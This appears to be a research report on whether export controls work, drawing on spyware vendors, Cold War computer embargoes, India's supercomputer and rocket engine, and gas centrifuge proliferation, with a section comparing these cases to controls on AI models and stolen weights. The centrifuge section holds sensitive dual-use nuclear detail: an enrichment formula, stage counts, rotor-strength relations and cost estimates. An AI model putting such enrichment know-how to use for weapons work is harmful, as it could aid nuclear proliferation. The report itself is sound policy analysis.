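The best public data on the trade come from the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024). Its researchers began with vendors that journalists and human rights groups had exposed, then searched company registries and other records for owners, investors and partners. They required at least two open sources for each entry. The first edition covered 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries, including 49 vendors. In *Mythical Beasts* (2025), Graham, Roberts and Bansal extended the data through 2024, expanding it to 561 entries in 46 countries.

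The sample covers only companies that someone has already noticed, and the study has no data on how customers used the products. The larger total is also weak evidence that the market grew, since only 43 of the 130 new entries dated from 2024. But the study shows how hard it is to regulate companies one at a time. Founders were involved in an average of 2.2 companies each. Candiru, an Israeli vendor, changed its name four times in nine years, and the parent company of Appin, an Indian vendor, was eventually renamed Sunkissed Organic Farms. However, only about seven of the original 49 vendors had changed their names.

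The researchers also found "jurisdiction hopping", in which vendors use subsidiaries or partners in other countries to reach customers or find looser rules. In 2017 the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a company in Cyprus called InReach. QuaDream later told a court that InReach existed only to promote QuaDream's products in the European Union. The two companies fell out in 2020 and went to court. QuaDream said it would close in 2023, after Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed its tools.

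Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator, is a clearer case of a vendor operating outside the export controls of its founder's home country. Its founder, Tal Dilian, is a former Israeli intelligence officer who built the group in Cyprus and then moved to Greece. It therefore avoided the Israeli export supervision that applied to its rivals, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Суд Греции заочно приговорил бывшего офицера АМАНа к 126 годам тюрьмы* (2026). Greece had its own export controls, but a European Parliament inquiry found that the Greek government had helped Predator reach Sudan, where a militia abused it. The strictness of export licensing depends on the government that issues the licences, and many governments were spyware customers themselves. According to the Atlantic Council, at least 80 countries have bought commercial spyware, and 14 of the 27 EU members bought it from a single vendor,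 NSO Group.

Even when a government acted, a vendor could survive. Italy revoked Hacking Team's export licence in 2016, but the company stayed in business, found a new owner and became Memento Labs in 2019.

### Measures against named firms and people

From 2021 the United States increasingly targeted vendors directly, wherever they were based. Courts in the United States and Greece also imposed penalties.

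| Measure | What it does | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a US trade blacklist | Suppliers need a licence to send the firm American goods, software or technology | NSO Group and Candiru (2021), four Intellexa companies (2023) |
| Purchasing ban | US agencies may not use commercial spyware that endangers national security | Any such product (2023) |
| Financial sanctions | Americans may not do business with the target, and banks freeze its US assets | Dilian, his partner Sara Hamou and five companies (2024) |
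| Visa bans | People involved in misused spyware, and their close family, may not enter the United States | Thirteen unnamed people by April 2024 |
| Lawsuits and prosecutions | Courts can award damages, forbid conduct or jail executives | NSO Group in the United States, Intellexa's executives in Greece |

NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, is the best evidence that such measures can damage a company. In January 2021 it was considering a share sale that would have valued it at $2 billion. The United States blacklisted it that November, and The Record reports that it then defaulted on $500 million of debt and that creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds agreed in 2025 to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars, less than a twentieth of the earlier valuation.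 The blacklisting was not the only cause, because NSO also faced press investigations and a lawsuit from WhatsApp. The company survived, and Calcalist says its finances had reportedly stabilised before the sale.

The sale may even free NSO from the Entity List. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, found that NSO had spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024 and was still on the list in March 2026. But the list applies only to foreign companies, so moving to an American corporate structure could make NSO's listing redundant. In April 2025, the American firm Integrity Partners bought Candiru for $30 million, reportedly to get around US restrictions (Panagiotopoulos 2026, *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*). The Entity List limits what Americans send to a company, but Graham and colleagues point out that it did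 not stop them investing in one. They found 31 US investors in the spyware market, up from 11 in the first edition.

Lawsuits have had mixed results. WhatsApp sued NSO for using its service to target about 1,400 people in 2019. According to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, a federal judge cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million in October 2025 but permanently banned NSO from targeting the app's users. NSO had told the court that such a ban could put it out of business. By June 2026, WhatsApp was accusing NSO of new attacks, according to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026).

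In October the judge declined to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp had not provided enough evidence. WhatsApp had held back details of how it found the suspicious accounts because it feared that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

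The case against Intellexa went further. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou and two others over the use of Predator in Greece. According to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026), the court capped their sentences at eight years and suspended them pending appeal. Prosecutors had cleared government agencies and officials in 2024, so the court convicted the suppliers but not the people who had ordered the surveillance. Eight victims are suing for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). The United States had lifted its sanctions on Hamou and two other people in December 2025, but not those on Dilian.

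These measures reach companies that move abroad, which licences often cannot, but they depend on one government's willingness to keep applying them. They also do little to reduce demand for spyware. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract in 2024 with Paragon, another Israeli vendor, and an American investment firm bought Paragon later that year.

### The leak of US government tools in 2017

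A government can also lose control of hacking tools it never meant to sell. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files and let an attacker run code on a machine without any action by its user.

Four weeks later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread, encrypting files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. According to the Atlantic Council, the Russian and Chinese governments also used EternalBlue.

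Export controls were irrelevant to the theft, and once the file was public there was no vendor to blacklist. But Microsoft had released a fix in March, a month before the leak. The worst damage was therefore to computers whose owners had not installed it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An Atlantic Council commentary argued in July 2026 that AI controls based on named countries and companies would fail, as spyware controls had. The US government had just lifted its June restrictions on two Anthropic models, and Chinese companies were accessing other American models through subsidiaries in Singapore. The commentary recommends extending export controls to resellers and investors, tracking individuals as well as companies, and getting allies to adopt similar rules.

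According to the commentary, QuaDream set up a foreign subsidiary to reach Europe after export controls restricted it. This main example is weaker than it looks, because the council's own 2024 study gives only a marketing purpose for the subsidiary and does not show that controls drove the move. The spyware cases also mostly involve sellers escaping their home governments, whereas with American AI services the sellers stay in the country and it is the buyers who conceal their identity. A frontier developer would find it much harder than a small spyware firm to move abroad, because it depends on enormous data centres. Mexico is a closer parallel. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers and brokers there, some of which sold Pegasus to government agencies under misleading contracts. This supports the commentary's advice to look beyond the named account holder.

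Anderson notes that spyware buyers also need help with installation, technical support and regular updates, so the vendor can see where its product has gone. The vendor can also cut a customer off, as Paragon did in Italy in 2025 after a scandal over the targeting of journalists and activists. The developer of a closed AI model has even more control, so the spyware record is somewhat more encouraging for closed models than the commentary suggests, provided that developers check who is using them.

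The comparison with Pegasus no longer holds once someone has copied a model's weights, because the new holder needs no further help from the developer. Stolen weights would be more like EternalBlue, except that a software maker can patch the flaw an exploit depends on, while no single fix would disable a copied model. Better defences could still make some of the model's uses less dangerous.

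## Computers and rocket engines withheld from the Soviet Union and India

Computers are harder to copy than programs, so controls on machines had a better chance of working than controls on encryption or spyware. For over four decades Western governments kept their best computers from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union copied most of what it wanted, but years late and never in the numbers its economy needed. The United States later kept a powerful computer and the technology for a rocket engine from India. India built a substitute for the computer within a few years and for the engine after about twenty.

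### CoCom

The United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces the committee to secret talks that ended in November 1949. CoCom had seven members at first and fifteen by 1953. They signed no treaty and probably had no written agreement. Decisions had to be unanimous, each member applied them through its own laws, and the committee had no power to punish anyone.

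American aid held the group together in its early years. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, over three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the Soviet bloc. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the allies wanted a shorter list of restricted exports.

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. The number of embargoed industrial items peaked at 285 in 1952, during the Korean War, fell to 118 in 1958 and was 149 in 1976. Members could ask for exceptions, and the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States was the strictest member but made about half the requests, probably because its companies led the world in computers. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom and sold some of the embargoed goods, but usually avoided sales that would provoke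 a serious dispute.

CoCom closed in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models restricted a running service. CoCom's members could not switch off a computer once it reached Moscow.

### Copying IBM and DEC

Soviet engineers had built their own working computers by the early 1950s. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, the American lead was overwhelming by the mid-1960s and was a problem for the other industrial countries too. West Germany and France fell behind without an embargo, but they could buy American machines.

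In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of large computers that could all run the same programs. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists objected and wanted to develop a domestic design. Starting from a 360 smuggled in through Poland, the bloc eventually made more than 15,000 copies, called Ryad ("series"). Soviet factories also copied the smaller PDP-11 computers of the American firm DEC.

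Copying saved the work of designing a computer and, more importantly, of writing software for it. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the bloc was by then using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. The Soviet versions of the PDP-11 could run DEC's programs unchanged.

But copying guaranteed a lag. Engineers could not start until the American machine existed, and then they had to get hold of one, work out its design and adapt it to Soviet factories. The first Ryad computers arrived about seven years after the IBM machines they imitated, and the second generation arrived seven to eight years after those it imitated. Soviet industry was roughly keeping pace with IBM but not catching up.

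The CIA also compared how long it took to copy hardware and software. A team with an American microprocessor needed one to four years to reverse engineer it, but a novice with a single copy of a program could immediately start making more. In this respect, AI chips are like the microprocessor and AI model weights like the program.

### Front companies and the Farewell documents

The Soviet Union stole much of the technology it copied. The best evidence came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen technology. Weiss recounts in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov volunteered to help French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and gave it 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB unit that collected foreign technology.

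The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes. In the first, weapons designers requested particular documents and sample products, making more than 3,500 requests a year by the early 1980s. Spies, trade officials and visiting scientists fulfilled about a third each year. Papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers an estimated five years and $55 million of research.

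The second programme bought equipment in bulk for factories. It used dummy companies, false export papers and Western middlemen, and more than 300 firms in over 30 countries took part. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, a West German trader named Richard Mueller at one time had more than 75 companies. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven DEC VAX computers, which were useful for designing chips, through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

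Weiss gives a higher success rate, two-thirds to three-quarters of requests, but his figure covers only Line X, a single KGB unit. The Pentagon's figure covers every agency's requests in a given year, including some fulfilled later. Either way, the embargo stopped many purchases, but the Soviet Union still got a steady supply of Western technology.

The theft did not always give the Soviet Union new weapons sooner. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the time needed to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same, because designers used the savings to make weapons more sophisticated. Its estimates of the savings came from Soviet managers, who had reason to exaggerate them. The Pentagon also had reason to stress Soviet gains, because it wanted tighter controls.

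The Farewell documents also gave the CIA a list of what the KGB still wanted. Weiss, then on Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed supplying altered versions of those items that would pass inspection and fail later. By his account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and faulty plans disrupted chemical plants. He thought the scheme would work even if the KGB discovered it, because the KGB would then distrust everything it had stolen. His verdict that the operation was a great success deserves some caution, since it was his idea. The documents did more obvious damage when the United States shared them with its allies, who expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, after which Line X's work in Europe collapsed.

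### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA compared the dates on which equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers.

| Technology | Soviet lag, as estimated in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes (large general-purpose computers) | 7 to 8 years |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 years |
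| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | About 18 years |
| Supercomputers | None yet, nine years after the first American one |

Comparing first deliveries understates the Soviet lag, because a factory that has made one machine may struggle to make a thousand. The CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and price would add about four years to the lag in mainframes. By the end of 1981 DEC had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s worldwide, while Soviet planners hoped to make 1,000 of their equivalents a year. The non-communist world probably made 100 to 1,000 times as many microprocessors as the Soviet Union.

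Other estimates were similar. Time magazine reported in the 1970s that the latest Soviet computers were ten to twenty times slower than current American ones. Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed by fifteen years in computers and microelectronics.

The CIA believed that the most important military and civilian projects had enough computers, and that the shortage fell on ordinary factories and the Soviet Union's allies. It found that a lack of computers had rarely delayed a particular weapon, although it had probably hindered missile defence and other work that needed very fast machines. The Soviet Union could get a technology for its armed forces without being able to spread it through the economy.

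### The embargo's share of the lag

The CIA blamed the Soviet lag on central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, managers with no incentive to take risks, and officials who feared that computers would weaken their control of information. It did not mention the embargo. The embargo may still have mattered, because the same analysts expected future Soviet progress to depend heavily on Western hardware and software.

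The Soviet car and chemical industries could buy from the West more freely than the computer industry could. Fiat helped build a huge car plant at Tolyatti in the late 1960s, sent or recruited many of the 2,500 Western technicians who worked there, and trained 2,500 Soviet technicians in Italy. The Soviet Union still renewed the contract in 1970 and 1975, apparently because its engineers had not improved much on the original technology. It also bought billions of dollars' worth of complete chemical plants but continued to lag in new products. Open trade in computers would therefore probably not have produced a Soviet computer maker comparable to IBM.

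A Japanese company built a factory in Yerevan to make a type of computer memory and handed it over in December 1976, with enough documentation to build more like it. The company itself stopped making that type of memory the same year. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first eighteen months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity, because the quality of Soviet metals was too poor.

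The best evidence that the embargo mattered comes from chips. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment in about a decade, much of it illegally, and its lag in microelectronics fell from between ten and twelve years to between four and six. If the equipment caused most of that improvement, lacking it had set the Soviet Union back about six years. That is probably an upper limit on the embargo's effect, since some of the equipment was legal to sell and Soviet engineers were also learning on their own.

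The embargo also worked on the largest computers. In 1974, after a study led by Weiss, President Nixon banned their sale but allowed the sale of somewhat more powerful small machines than before. The study found that the Soviet Union could afford few imports and would therefore choose the most powerful computers, which were useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. Line X never obtained the design of a supercomputer, and Soviet engineers could not build one on their own. The shortage of money also suggests that lifting the embargo would not have made American computers common in Soviet offices.

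The embargo is harder to separate from the Soviet decision to copy IBM machines. Cappiello (2010) argues that Western controls and Soviet policy influenced each other and together widened the gap far more than either side expected. If the Soviet Union had been free to buy IBM machines, it might have had less reason to clone them. But copying was also cheap and came with software, so the embargo was only one reason for it.

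### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom also restricted machine tools, and one illegal sale became its best-known failure. In October 1980 the KGB told an executive of Wako Koeki, a Japanese trading company, that it wanted a robot to make propellers for large ships. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, supplied milling machines that could cut along nine axes, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied their control computers. The export papers described them as simpler machines. The first four machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad for about $17 million.

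A submarine's propeller makes noise partly because its blades create bubbles that collapse in the water. Precisely shaped blades can turn faster before bubbles form, which makes the submarine harder to find. Soviet submarines did become much quieter in the 1980s. American estimates of the cost of regaining the lost advantage ran into the billions of dollars, and even $1 billion would be almost sixty times the price of the four machines.

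The machines were not the only cause. Soviet designers had been working on quieter submarines since the 1970s, partly because the American spy John Walker had revealed how easily the US Navy could track them. Investigators also found that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools. Still, a few production machines can be worth far more to a buyer than the same number of finished products, because they keep making parts for decades.

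Kazuo Kumagai, who worked for Wako Koeki, reported the sale in 1985 after CoCom's own checks had failed to catch it. Japan prosecuted two Toshiba Machine executives, and the United States imposed sanctions on both manufacturers.

### India's supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a powerful Cray supercomputer. The United States worried that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. After long negotiations, the United States sold India a smaller Cray for weather forecasting, with conditions on its use, and blocked the sale of a more powerful machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore.

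In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build an alternative to the Cray supercomputer. The centre finished its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. A Cray relied on a few very fast processors built specially for it, whereas PARAM divided each problem among many ordinary processors that worked at the same time and exchanged results. These processors were transputers, which anyone could buy from the British company Inmos and which had built-in connections for linking them together. Because the Indian engineers could buy the chips, they had to design only the network between them and the software that split up each problem.

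PARAM was only a partial replacement for the two-processor Cray that India had wanted. A version with 256 processors could in theory perform a billion calculations a second, roughly twice the Cray's peak. In practice it performed 100 to 200 million, because its processors spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. Indian accounts sometimes describe PARAM as 28 times as powerful as the Cray, which these figures do not support. Still, within a few years of the refusal, India had a useful supercomputer and a team that knew how to build larger ones.

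### India's rocket engine

India's space agency, ISRO, also wanted an engine for the upper stage of a rocket that could carry heavy communications satellites. The most efficient engines for this purpose burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and are called cryogenic because both must be kept extremely cold. In January 1991 ISRO agreed to buy engines and the technology to make them from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos.

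The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial countries had set up in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Its members agreed to restrict exports of rockets that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the technology for building them. Russia was not a member, but in May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. In 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the technology and sell India only finished rocket stages.

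ISRO started its own cryogenic project in 1994. It flew a rocket with a Russian upper stage in 2001. Its first flight with an Indian upper stage failed in April 2010, and the second succeeded on 5 January 2014, almost twenty years after the project began.

The engine took so much longer than the computer because India could not buy the engine's main parts. Its liquid hydrogen fuel boils at −253°C, while the burning gas a short distance away is hotter than 3,000°C. The pumps turn tens of thousands of times a minute, and their bearings and seals must work at temperatures that freeze ordinary lubricants. Engineers needed special alloys, new welding methods and test stands that could safely handle liquid hydrogen. They also needed tacit knowledge, which Russian engineers would have passed on by working alongside them.

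Mistakes also took longer to fix in rocket engines than in computers. PARAM's programmers could fix an error and run the program again the same day. ISRO ran its upper stage successfully on the ground in 2007, but in the 2010 flight a fuel pump stopped soon after the engine ignited. The failure destroyed the rocket and its satellite. The next attempt came nearly four years later, after engineers had redesigned the pump and tested ignition in a vacuum.

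The American objection was only part of the reason the engine took India twenty years. India had received the technology for a simpler engine from France in 1974, with Indian engineers working in French facilities, but did not test an Indian-made version until 1985. Even with full Russian help, a cryogenic engine might have taken ten years. Indian police also arrested the project's director, Nambi Narayanan, in 1994 on espionage charges that investigators later found to be false. A fair guess is that the denial delayed India's engine by about ten years and its satellite launches by less, since India could use the Russian stages in the meantime.

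Withholding cryogenic engines from India was among the most effective denials of a technology, but it was one of the least useful for the purpose the Americans gave, because it did little to stop Indian missiles. Cryogenic engines suit satellite launchers better than weapons, because a missile cannot stand ready for long with liquid hydrogen in its tanks. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel, and in 2012 India tested one with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, two years before its cryogenic engine worked in flight.

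Woodward and Rogoyski describe a similar reaction to American control of satellite navigation. The United States could deny others GPS in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Building a substitute takes longest when the buyer has to recreate an entire industry, as ISRO did, and is much quicker when other countries sell suitable parts.

### The end of the supercomputer thresholds

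PARAM was an early sign of a problem that eventually undermined American controls on supercomputers. The rules required a licence for computers whose theoretical speed exceeded a set limit. In the early 1990s the United States defined a supercomputer as one that could perform at least 195 million operations a second. It raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994. From 1996 the limits for India, China and Russia were 2,000 million for military buyers and 7,000 million for civilian ones.

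Ordinary processors soon reached those speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as the first personal computer that the US government classed as a weapon. By 2002 the limit had risen to 190 billion operations a second, nearly a thousand times the early figure, having doubled about every thirteen months.

Clusters of ordinary PCs made the limits even harder to enforce. In 1994 two NASA researchers, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, linked sixteen PC processors with standard network cables and free software to make one parallel computer. A buyer who was denied a large computer could do the same with a hundred small ones, none of which needed a licence. Clusters were slower than supercomputers on problems whose parts had to exchange data constantly, but they worked well for many scientific calculations.

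*Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the American system, argued that controlling powerful computers was increasingly futile because US companies no longer had a monopoly on them. It also complained that about 40% of American industrial exports needed a licence. Officials kept raising the limits above which computers needed a licence, because low limits would have covered office computers. More recent American limits on AI chips partly avoid this problem because they apply to individual processors as well as finished computers.

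## How gas centrifuges spread despite secrecy and export controls

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube that enriches uranium. Like India's rocket engine, it requires precise engineering. From 1960, the United States and its allies tried to keep the best designs secret, and they later restricted exports of the parts. About twenty countries have pursued centrifuges anyway, and most of them developed a simple machine on their own, usually in one to three years. Pakistan, which worked from stolen drawings of a more advanced machine, took about six years, and Libya, which bought drawings and parts, never succeeded.

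### Why enrichment is the hard step

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and bomb makers usually want at least 90%. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers have to separate the two by a tiny difference in weight. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making the material as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Designing the weapon is easier, and the United States dropped its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design. Bunn (2004), in *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, told students that most states could make at least a crude bomb once they had enough material.

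Engineers feed the centrifuge with uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. The spin presses the gas against the wall of the tube, and the heavier molecules move outwards slightly more than the lighter ones. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is therefore higher at the centre than at the wall, by a factor of

α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v² / 2RT]

where M₂ − M₁ is the difference in molecular weight, v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The difference in weight is only three grams per mole. At 300 metres a second, the speed of the best West German machine in 1960, the factor is about 1.06. Engineers raise it to between 1.2 and 1.5 by making the gas circulate along the tube, which carries the lighter molecules to one end.

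Enriching natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 means raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 from about 1:138 to 9:1, a factor of roughly 1,240. If each centrifuge stage multiplies the ratio by 1.2, that takes 39 stages. Gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers, multiplies the ratio by at most 1.004 per stage, so it needs about 1,800 stages. One centrifuge handles only milligrams of gas a second, so a plant runs many side by side at each stage, in an arrangement called a cascade.

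*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department, comparing a wartime diffusion plant with later centrifuge plants. The diffusion plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could have fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

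A centrifuge plant is hard to find. According to Wood and colleagues, it uses about as much power per square metre as a restaurant, and it leaks so little gas that inspectors cannot detect it from more than a few kilometres away. Owners can also claim a peaceful purpose, because most power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium. A plant that fuels a single large reactor could make enough material for dozens of bombs a year, and its operators could begin switching to bomb material within days.

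### Keeping the design secret

The United States began denying gas centrifuges to other countries when the machines were still of little use for making bombs. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small ones from a firm in West Germany, which the Allies still occupied, and American officials refused to allow the sale. Burr (2015) notes in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that the three machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

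American engineers abandoned the centrifuge during the Second World War because their trial machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union solved the problem in 1953 with a short, simple machine developed with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956, and the US Atomic Energy Commission later hired him to rebuild the machine at the University of Virginia. The US government released his reports to the public between 1958 and 1960 because officials doubted that the design had much potential and found it awkward to classify a foreigner's work.

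They soon changed their minds. In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge, told the Atomic Energy Commission that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) summarises the estimates. An industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce bomb material, Brazil or Israel about six and a half, and Egypt or Cuba about eight, with outside help.

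In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify further work on centrifuges. John McCone, chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying". By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for information on nuclear weapons. But the four governments' talks leaked, and a front-page story in the New York Times made the centrifuge better known around the world.

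The agreement protected later improvements, but it came too late to protect the basic design. France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil started programmes between 1960 and 1979, and Kemp found that almost all new programmes in this period worked from Zippe's reports.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Governments put more effort into controlling equipment after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and in 1978 published a "trigger list" of items made specially for nuclear use, including enrichment equipment. Selling any listed item triggers a requirement for international inspections.

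The list left out dual-use goods such as machine tools, which a buyer could use to make the listed equipment at home. The exporters knew about this gap, and Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to explain why they left it open. France refused to make sales conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear sites, and the other members stopped meeting until 1991 instead of working on the problems they could solve. Britain had information by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods, but coordinating controls on particular items with other exporters took several years.

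The group revived after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had relied on dual-use imports. A British minister told Parliament that 27 countries had agreed on a list of dual-use goods to control at a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992 (Hansard, 1992). Controls now cover centrifuge bearings, precision machine tools and very strong steel and aluminium. Strength matters because a rotor's top speed is roughly the square root of its material's strength-to-density ratio, and a faster rotor separates much more uranium.

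The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members, and its rules are not legally binding. Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in 2001 although 32 of the 34 members at the time opposed the shipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. In 2004 the members adopted a catch-all rule for unlisted goods, which helps only if someone already suspects the buyer.

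Pakistan built its centrifuges while the Nuclear Suppliers Group was not meeting. Its success is therefore good evidence that patchy controls fail, but weaker evidence about the stricter controls that came later.

### Kemp's study of twenty programmes

Kemp thinks that even strict controls would not have stopped most centrifuge programmes. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, which counts 21 programmes, the research drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

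According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), seventeen of the twenty countries it examines began with small, simple centrifuges that export controls do not effectively cover. Fourteen developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the number at thirteen. He was Britain's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

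Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototype centrifuges in one to two years. Programmes took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a machine ready for mass production. The American and British teams that started in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each. They had ordinary metalworking equipment and almost no prior knowledge of centrifuges, and they finished in about 15 months. Australia's programme, the slowest of the independent ones, took almost six years, but it never employed more than six people.

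Mass-producing the machines took more workers but less skill. Kemp reports that the British hired unskilled labourers to make parts on an assembly line. He estimates that about 5,000 simple machines could produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. In 1959 a German firm offered a machine of this kind for $235, or about $1,800 in 2012 money. At that price, 5,000 machines would cost about $9 million, not counting the building, pipes and control systems.

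Export controls do little to stop a programme like this, because most countries can make the restricted parts themselves or do without them. The British, for example, ran their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers. Spies often miss such programmes too. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it 34 years later, when the Russians mentioned it. Kemp concludes that technology was a real barrier in the 1950s but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should now concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons.

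Some of these figures make the task look easier than it was. The 25 months cover only developing a machine, not building a plant or producing bomb material. Union Carbide's estimates included those steps, and in 1964 the company raised its figure for an industrial country with no knowledge of American work from five years to eight. The British were also less independent than they appear, because the United States gave them centrifuge technology in 1960. More than half of the twenty countries were industrial, so Kemp's claim that nearly any country could now build a simple centrifuge depends on the spread of better tools and information since then. The twenty also include Libya, whose programme Kemp elsewhere says never succeeded.

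Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. Nextgov's *Expert* reports that he thinks they still restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and create further difficulties for states that run research badly. Jenkins reads the study similarly and thinks controls can make the work slower and harder.

Italy, Sweden, Japan and Australia all had centrifuge programmes but never built nuclear weapons. Kemp attributes this restraint to good relations with the United States and a general belief that responsible countries do without nuclear weapons. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which nearly all states have promised not to acquire them. If they are right, this restraint is evidence for reducing demand for weapons rather than for controlling supply.

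### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. In 1975 he stole centrifuge designs and information on suppliers, which he used to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery uses Khan's network to argue that a technology can spread and still slow down the countries that receive it.

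Khan stole a design that Urenco had already abandoned. Its long rotor consisted of several tubes joined by flexible bellows. Longer rotors separate more uranium, but they bend and vibrate at certain speeds as they accelerate, and the bellows have to absorb the movement. The drawings were incomplete and partly wrong. They also did not convey the designers' tacit knowledge, such as why they chose particular materials and dimensions.

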